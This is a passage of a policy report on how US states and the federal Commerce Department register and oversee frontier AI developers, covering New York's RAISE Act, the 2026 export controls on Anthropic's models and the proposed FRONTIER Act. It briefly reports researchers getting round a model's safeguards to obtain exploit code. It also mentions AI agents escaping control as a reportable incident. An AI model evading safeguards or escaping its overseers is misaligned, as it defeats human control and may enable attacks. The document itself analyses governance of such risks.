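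The daily fine could also cause trouble because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", while the Act defines only a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer". Legislators plainly meant large frontier developers, and a court would probably read it that way, but a company contesting its first fine would have good reason to raise the point. The state may act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

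Attorney General Letitia James announced ASSET (AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency), her own team for the larger cases, on 17 November 2026. It will bring cases under the RAISE Act and similar laws, help other investigators in her office and propose policy. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, and James is still hiring the rest of the team, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

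### What a financial regulator can do

DFS has spent years checking whether companies keep their own security commitments. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to maintain a security programme and file yearly compliance statements. They must also report a cybersecurity incident through the department's online portal within 72 hours of determining that it happened, according to Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*. A bank's security programme is similar to a developer's safety framework in that the company writes much of the detail itself and the regulator has to find out whether the staff follow it.

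Companies have paid penalties for breaking these rules. In November 2024 the car insurers GEICO and Travelers agreed to pay $9.75 million and $1.55 million after hackers stole customers' driving-licence numbers through their systems. DFS and the Attorney General brought those cases jointly, so the two offices that share responsibility for the RAISE Act have worked together before. In January 2025 PayPal agreed to pay DFS $2 million after the department found, among other things, that the company did not use qualified staff for important security work.

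Part 500 also gave DFS practice in deciding which incidents companies should report. When DFS proposed stricter rules in 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected that the triggers would make companies report too much, and asked that only material incidents count. The RAISE Act is unlikely to have that problem, because it defines an incident so narrowly that the office may receive hardly any reports. The office may then find it difficult to tell whether a year was safe or companies interpreted the definition in their own favor.

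The department's experience with cryptocurrency is perhaps a better guide, because that industry was also new to it. Asrow ran the division that licensed and supervised cryptocurrency companies before she became acting head. She told state legislators that under her leadership the department had tripled its cryptocurrency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions (Asrow, 2026, *Statement by DFS Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow at the Joint Legislative Public*). She was asking for a budget, but DFS still appears able to build a specialist team and willing to use it.

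Much of the department's strength in finance comes from powers that the RAISE Act does not give it. A cryptocurrency company needs a licence from DFS, whose examiners can go through the company's records, but a frontier developer needs no licence. The law firm Alston & Bird says the Act significantly expands the department's authority by extending it to AI developers outside finance, yet the Act does not let DFS examine a developer, demand its internal test results or test a model. DFS would have to put such a power into a rule or find one in older law, and a developer could challenge either in court. The office can therefore compare a company's filings with what it publishes, but it may have to rely on the Attorney General to get anything further.

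### Learning about models

DFS has regulated companies that use AI, which is different from overseeing companies that build it. The three pieces of guidance that Asrow says she developed in 2024 covered AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, customer service at cryptocurrency companies, and cybersecurity risks. To judge a quarterly risk summary, officials need to know, for example, whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons was any good. Someone who can tell whether an insurer's pricing model discriminates does not necessarily have that expertise.

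Asrow's answer, in effect, is that DFS learns about new technology by hiring specialists and using the technology itself. She told legislators that she had made recruiting experts a priority and that, at the end of 2025, she had introduced the department's first policy for its own use of AI, partly so that staff would understand AI's risks and limits. This is sensible, but using a chatbot for research teaches an official little about how a model behaves during training or whether it might deceive its testers.

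On 10 November 2026, Hochul also opened a state research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' safety frameworks. According to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026), it will bring together 80 experts. Its interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. Researchers will use the computers of Empire AI, a public-private consortium with about $500 million in funding.

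This could reduce the conflict between skill and independence, because university researchers can know the subject without working for a developer. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* observes, so it cannot examine unreleased models. The office may share confidential summaries with other government bodies, and it could argue that a centre at a state university qualifies. However, some of the centre's experts come from private universities, so for now the people best able to judge the summaries may not be allowed to read them.

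### The office at the end of 2026

The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul proposed it in January 2026 as part of a plan for online safety. Asrow described it as a central body for "digital safety and technological governance", a much broader job than keeping the frontier register. She also called it "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", but the Act puts it inside DFS. It reports to the department's head, whom the governor appoints, so it has little formal independence from the department or the governor.

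The office's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, whom Hochul named deputy director for the RAISE Act in September. He is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University and used to head compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That background suits writing forms and checking frameworks better than reading test results. DFS staff experienced in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act when he arrived, and more full-time staff were due in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state had not announced the office's final size, but its $10.4 million budget is about 17 times what California's governor requested for the emergency agency's work on SB 53.

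The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, but registration did not become compulsory until section 1428 took effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that registered before then had no legal duty to do so. In September, Spangler and WRFA both reported that the state would start requiring registration in November, although WRFA also gave 1 January 2027 as the start for disclosure statements.

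In practice the difference is small. A large developer that operates in New York on 1 January without a current statement will break the law that day, and DFS has told companies to finish registering by then, which gives them just over seven weeks from the opening of the portal. The deadline is harder for a company near the revenue threshold, because it must know on 1 January whether its revenue exceeded $500 million in the calendar year that ended the day before.

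## The US Commerce Department's attempt to use powers it already had

California, Illinois and New York each passed a new law to require filings from developers, while the federal government tried to use existing laws. In October 2023 President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from frontier developers under a law dating from the Korean War. This is the only federal scheme so far that has required them to report, and it lasted less than 15 months before President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order. In June 2026 the department turned to its existing power over exports, and Anthropic withdrew its two newest models for 18 days.

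### A Korean War law and a bureau that ran surveys

Executive Order 14110 covered any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general-purpose model that people could misuse to threaten national security. Commerce had to make these companies report "on an ongoing basis" on:

- the training of the model and the security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
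- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model

Companies with a large enough computing cluster had to report that too.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to let the government make private industry produce what the country needed in an emergency. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and a 2012 order had already delegated that power to Commerce, as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*.

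Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was the obvious candidate. It already used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence and had regulations for collecting the answers. It also runs export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad.

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes section 705 as a power to take testimony and inspect a company's "books, records and properties". Neither California's emergency agency nor New York's new office has this power under its state's frontier AI law. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A large developer could easily afford the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

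The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had less experience with the subject, having last assessed the American AI industry in 1994. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members of Congress asked in July 2026 whether BIS had analysed a frontier model itself, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is also part of Commerce, so the department had both the legal power and the technical skill, but in separate offices.

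### What BIS proposed to collect

By the end of January 2024, before it had written a rule, the Commerce Department was requiring companies to report every time they trained a new large language model and to share the safety results. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce secretary, described the scheme as a survey. Six months later, according to Bullock and colleagues, the department had published almost nothing else about the scheme.

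In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirements in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second over a network running at 300 gigabits a second or faster. Biden's order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits a second (Mayer Brown, 2024), so the proposal narrowed the rule for clusters.

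A cluster that just met the cluster threshold would take about 12 days to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations if it ran at full efficiency, so BIS would have known about most machines capable of training a frontier model, whoever owned them. Only a handful of developers could have reached the model threshold, but the cluster rule could also have covered a cloud company that rented out its computers and trained no models itself.

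Companies would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, then answer questions from BIS. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and red-teaming results, according to Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*.

The Commerce Department's attempt was much closer to a true model register than anything the states have built. It also covered planned training, which the McKernon and Hadfield designs left out.

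BIS would have kept everything it received confidential under its existing survey regulations, according to Locke Lord (2024). This secrecy was the weakness of the approach, because BIS would have had to find errors and missing companies itself, probably with CAISI's help.

BIS took comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began. The revocation removed the instruction for BIS to use section 705 on AI developers but did not change section 705 itself, so a later president could give that instruction again.

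### Whether the law could support a permanent register

Bullock and colleagues looked for every existing federal power that might help the government track or license frontier AI. They ranked the Defense Production Act and export controls among the most promising, ahead of consumer-protection law and a long list of weaker candidates. But they thought no combination of existing powers could provide complete oversight, which would almost certainly need a new statute.

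Critics of Biden's order argued that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments legally dubious. A reporting requirement restricts very little, and Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

They were more troubled by how long the duty would last. Earlier surveys had recorded an industry at one moment, whereas Biden's order set up indefinite reporting in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark suggests how unusual a standing register would be, though it does not bind a court.

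The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, went further, calling important parts of the order a significant overreach of the president's statutory authority. Ball and Frazier describe the part of the Act that contains section 705 as a "potpourri" of provisions meant mainly to help officials administer the rest. But they are criticising a proposal to make developers submit models for government vetting before release, which demands much more than reporting. The results of a test that a company has already run are plainly "information", but access to the model itself is hard to describe that way. Section 705 is therefore a better basis for a register than for a testing programme.

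The Supreme Court made any such argument riskier in June 2024. For 40 years, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over whether a Commerce agency could make herring boats pay for on-board observers, and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. When BIS published its proposal less than three months later, it could no longer count on a court to defer to its reading of a law from 1950.

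The scheme could have survived the ruling, because Congress can still expressly give officials discretion, and section 705 covers whatever information the president deems "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. But the Act contains no rules for AI developers, so the government would have had to explain what a permanent register of them helped it to administer. It could easily have justified a survey of AI's importance to defence, but quarterly reports on a company's general safety work would have been harder to justify. No court had ruled on the order by the time it ended.

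Congress also has to renew the Act every few years, and the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025. Any register built on the Act would need Congress to keep renewing a law whose main purpose has nothing to do with AI.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

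Late on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

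The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including less capable ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

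On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he lifted the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for taking Fable offline was weaker than Sacks suggested.

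In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The last promise resembles the incident-reporting duties in state law, but it binds only Anthropic. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence rule if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter set no criteria for that decision and provided no right to a hearing or appeal.

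### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something. BIS had sent such letters to semiconductor companies selling to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

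One regulation that Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. His order covered foreigners from every country, and he did not identify a military-intelligence use, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The order also depended on the unsettled question of what a company exports when a foreigner uses its model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible answers.

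| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so they could keep using the model |
| Answers containing controlled information, such as help with cyberattack tools | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole |
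| Any use of the model | Every foreign user, including those in the United States | BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules |

The broadest answer is the weakest of the three, but the government needed it because only a control on all use would have taken Fable away from ordinary foreign users. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules apply only to a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. Commerce could reply that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But these rules exclude finished programs, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing controls clearly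 covered it.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least facially plausible, while the Harvard analysis found its legal backing novel and uncertain. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never need to decide whether they were lawful. *Loper Bright* might have helped a challenger less than it first appears, because the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

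### Acting quickly without a procedure

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use the term "presidential regulation" for a president's direct use of broad powers to impose new economic rules. Before the Anthropic order, they had given Biden's rules for AI developers as an example. A president can skip procedures that bind agencies, and judges defer more to presidents on foreign affairs and national security. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that the resulting rules are less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency regulations. They also expect presidents to use the method more, partly because Congress is deadlocked and recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules harder to defend. *Loper Bright*, one of those decisions, may therefore lead to more of the regulation that courts find hardest to check.

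*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the criticism to the Anthropic order. The criticism fits the order's effects better than its form, since the Commerce Department issued the order under a statute. BIS published its 2024 proposal and invited comments, whereas Lutnick's letter became public only because Anthropic announced the ban and Bloomberg obtained a copy. The BIS proposal's main defect was that it depended on one president's order.

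Still, there is a case for letting officials act by letter. A letter takes effect at once, while a rule that goes through public comment takes months. If Amazon's technique had turned Fable into a cyber weapon, each day the model stayed online would have given attackers more time, and no existing federal law was written to stop a release. According to Sacks, the government had also first asked Anthropic to act. Such letters have often preceded public export rules, so they can serve as a stopgap while officials write better rules.

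But speed makes it more important that someone checks the facts, and few people did here. Kessler told Congress that BIS had not put the letter through interagency review because the law did not require it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they did not have to approve the letter that imposed the licence requirement. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria he had used, and whether other public models had the same capability. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that no one could have predicted the order.

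Because the department published no reasons, it was also impossible to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court over it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export ban, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves that Lutnick acted on a grudge, but people have less need to guess at an administrator's motives when it explains its decisions.

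The speed also harmed foreign governments. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The episode has changed what "voluntary" means in federal AI policy. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence. When asked how he would get the next company to cooperate, Kessler said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. OpenAI had already restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*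 (Gold, 2026), OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

That threat would also affect a register at BIS, because developers would be filing their red-teaming results with the office that can take their models away from foreign customers. After June 2026, their lawyers would review every sentence of a filing with that in mind. The offices in California and New York have no such power. Bills in Congress would give Commerce express powers over frontier models, and could also require published criteria and a right of appeal. Kessler told members of Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" when he was asking them to raise his bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

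## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals: a new office in the Commerce Department

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on laws that Congress had written for other purposes. On 23 July, about three weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would give his department powers designed for frontier AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to keep a national register of large developers, write rules for their safety frameworks and license the private organisations that check them. Seven weeks before introducing the bill, the two legislators had proposed giving much of this work to CAISI.

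### Who files, and what the office receives

The bill divides developers by size, and larger ones have all the duties of smaller ones plus some of their own. It defines a frontier developer as California does, by the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. It counts as very large if its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its spending was at least $10 billion.

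The spending test is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, although theirs requires $1 billion of spending in a single year. The revenue test weakens the spending test, because a laboratory that spent $3 billion on training and sold nothing would not count as large, so it would not have to register or publish a safety framework.

| Filing with the Under Secretary | Who it concerns | When |
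|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | From a year after enactment, renewed yearly or when details change |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Audit of whether the company followed its own framework | Large developers | Yearly |
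| Independent assessment of whether the company's safeguards are good enough | Very large developers | At least every six months |

The disclosure statement copies New York's almost word for word, including the rule about owners of 5% or more. Like New York's, it lacks a list of the company's models. The Under Secretary would publish the names of companies that file.

The incident rules go further than those in California and New York. A company would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably qualify. The dozens of other cases OpenAI disclosed to California's Attorney General might also qualify, so the federal office could receive far more reports than New York's.

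The bill exempts the independent assessments from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, but not the incident reports or quarterly summaries. The Under Secretary must restrict access to those reports and summaries, but would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, if a journalist requested a copy.

The drafting is also inconsistent about audits. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, as in Illinois. Another requires developers to send the office an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which seems to include the same report.

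### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whose content California leaves to the companies
- procedures for licensing and supervising independent verification organisations
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to require a new disclosure

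Within the same 180 days, the office would also have to open confidential channels for incident reports and risk summaries.

Each regulation must go through public notice and comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security already had staff, but it did not finish its much narrower reporting rule in the four months before President Trump ended the reporting scheme. A new Under Secretary would have to recruit staff before writing any regulations.

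Large developers would have to publish frameworks, commission audits and register a year after enactment, even if the rules missed their deadline. But the law's strictest requirement, an independent assessment for very large developers, would start only a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation able to do one, so a slow office would delay it.

The Under Secretary could also raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but could not lower them. The office would have to review them every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, considering progress in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If officials concluded that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was dangerous, they could only ask Congress to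 change the law.

The limit does stop the office from gradually regulating smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Requiring congressional approval for any reduction would have protected start-ups while still letting officials propose reductions.

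### Licensing the checkers

A very large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than the yearly audit, which covers only whether a company followed its own written procedures. There is no agreed method for weighing, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

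The Under Secretary would have to answer a version of this question before any assessment began. To license an organisation, the office must find that every part of the organisation's testing plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Expert panels could advise, but the official who signs the licence needs to understand their advice. Licensing would therefore require more technical skill than keeping the register.

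As in Illinois, the developer would hire and pay the organisation that checks it. The bill tries to counter the resulting pressure to overlook problems by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The organisation could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

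Lawsuits would add little to that pressure. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed organisation only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters of this immunity can argue that no firm would accept the work if one missed danger could bankrupt it. But the immunity leaves the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences as the main safeguard, and in a small market with only one licensed organisation, revoking its licence would leave developers with nobody to hire.

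The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model, and could see the unredacted report and its supporting material. The bill does not let the office test a model itself or inspect a developer's premises, so its information about what happens inside the biggest companies would come largely from people those companies pay.

### Fees and penalties

The Under Secretary would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the registration provisions. The fee could not pay for the expensive parts of the job, which are writing framework rules, reading incident reports and supervising verifiers. New York, by contrast, charges large developers the full cost of operating its office.

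The federal penalties would be much heavier than the states'. An unregistered large developer would owe $10,000 a day, which is ten times New York's fine and adds up to $3.65 million after a year. For other breaches of the transparency and reporting rules, the maximum would be $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as another violation. A company that withheld a report for a year could therefore owe up to $365 million, while California's maximum for any violation is $1 million. Unlike California's, these penalties would also apply to smaller frontier developers.

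The Under Secretary could not collect this money. To collect it, the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the filings would have to go to court. States could therefore act if federal officials did not, but a state's case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. A Justice Department that disliked a state's suit could delay it by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

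### The Secretary's emergency orders

The power to stop a model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Under Secretary but need not follow the advice. The grounds for an order are an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of harm on the same scale as in California's definition. An order could restrict a model's training, its release or its use inside the company.

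The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings.

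A company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. If the company applied on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

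Anyone who broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic the basis of his June order and the conditions for lifting it, and to notify Congress within three days. Anthropic might still have waited longer for a decision than the 18 days its models were offline. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited ordinary export policy, or a danger too small to count as catastrophic, could argue that older powers still applied.

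Anthropic has drafted its own bill, under which Commerce could act only through a federal judge. The company has an obvious interest in this design after it lost both of its newest models because of one official's letter. The advantage is that someone outside the department would review the evidence before customers lost access. Judges already issue temporary orders within hours in other emergencies, so the extra step need not take weeks. However, a judge would know less about frontier models than Commerce's specialists and would have to choose between their account and that of the company's engineers. The government would still need its own experts, who would have to persuade the judge at very short notice.

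### How CAISI dropped out of the bill

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have given CAISI a basis in law and sent incident reports there, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). CAISI would also have licensed the verification organisations, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the text on CAISI to an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act.

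| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Who appoints its head | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus licensing fees | Registration fees |
| Hiring | Higher pay for critical technical experts | No special powers |
| How long its powers last | Three years | No end date |
| State laws | Three-year block on laws about model development | Block in three areas, with no end date |

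A Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax describes the June draft's pay provision and its three-year limit on CAISI's authority. That limit would have made recruitment harder, since an expert might hesitate to leave a well-paid job for an office that could soon lose its powers. The FRONTIER Act removes the limit, along with the money and the special pay. It does not mention CAISI, and it creates the Under Secretary's post in a single sentence among the definitions.

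The bill would give a new official some of the broadest powers over frontier AI in the federal government, but it does not authorise any general funding for the official's office. New York budgeted $10.4 million for a register, incident reports and quarterly summaries. The federal office would handle all of these, as well as national safety rules and a licensing system. Without higher pay, it would also have to compete for staff with the companies it supervises while offering ordinary government salaries.

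Another problem is that the Secretary alone would choose this Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates Commerce's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The Senate could not question the nominee about ties to developers. The Under Secretary would also have little independence to resist if the Secretary wanted to spare or pursue a particular company.

In their public case for the bill, the sponsors do not answer the complaint about money. Obernolte spoke of clear rules, independent evaluation and timely incident reports, and Franklin spoke of protecting smaller innovators. One backer of the June draft had said he was already seeking extra money for CAISI through the yearly spending bills, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Congress could fund the new office the same way, but annual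 funding is the least secure kind, and his request was for CAISI, which the new bill leaves out.

### CAISI as an alternative

CAISI's main advantage is experience. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, test new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart examined models from both companies. Its researchers also tested Fable 5's safeguards during the export-control dispute, and the Bureau of Industry and Security leaves the analysis of frontier models to the center.

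The center's legal position is weak. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and a year later Congress had still not formally authorised it, FedScoop reported. It has since received a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no power to demand documents or fine anyone, and a Commerce secretary can change its mission without new legislation.

The center also lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had come from outside government, around the time the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the center's capacity and independence. CAISI's past tests are therefore better evidence of what a government team can do than of what the current team could take on immediately.

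CAISI should arguably also stay out of enforcement even if it had no problems of its own. Developers show it unreleased models voluntarily. If a tester finds a flaw, the company can fix it and has reason to invite the tester back. If the same finding could lead to a penalty of $1 million a day, the company's lawyers would want to limit what testers saw and when. The government could then lose the knowledge it needs to use its enforcement power well.

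But this argument holds only if access remains voluntary. New York's bank examiners see confidential records at companies their department can fine, because the law requires those companies to cooperate. Congress could likewise give CAISI a right to test frontier models. The center also isn't fully separate from enforcement now. It answers to the same Secretary who signed the export letter, so a developer already has reason to wonder who else in the department will hear about a flaw.

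CAISI would be most likely to lose access to developers' models if Congress let it penalize developers without giving it a right to test. The FRONTIER Act avoids that by leaving CAISI unchanged, but this leaves the Under Secretary without the government's most experienced testers. Lutnick could lend them to the new office. That might be the only way to write the licensing rules in 180 days, but developers would then see the same people involved in both voluntary testing and licensing.

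### Other designs within Commerce

Senators had already proposed an AI review office in Commerce in 2024, in the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations.

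At least every two years, the Secretary would have sent Congress any recommended changes to that definition based on models' capabilities, and could have recommended covering a dangerous model that used less computation. Congress would have had to approve any change, which is slower than issuing a regulation, but the FRONTIER Act has no formal process for lowering the threshold.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI. NIST develops measurements and voluntary standards with industry and does not normally punish companies. It would be well suited to defining a good test or deciding how to count training compute. If Congress also wanted to penalise companies for missing reports, NIST would need a partner with enforcement powers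 or would have to become a different kind of agency.

A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation under Commerce's existing under secretary for standards. The amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the center within 60 days. That committee shares responsibility for the FRONTIER Act with the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If both bills advanced, Congress would have to decide how to divide the work between the center and the new Under Secretary.

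### What would happen to the state laws

Whether a federal register would replace the state registers or sit on top of them depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of laws the section targets.

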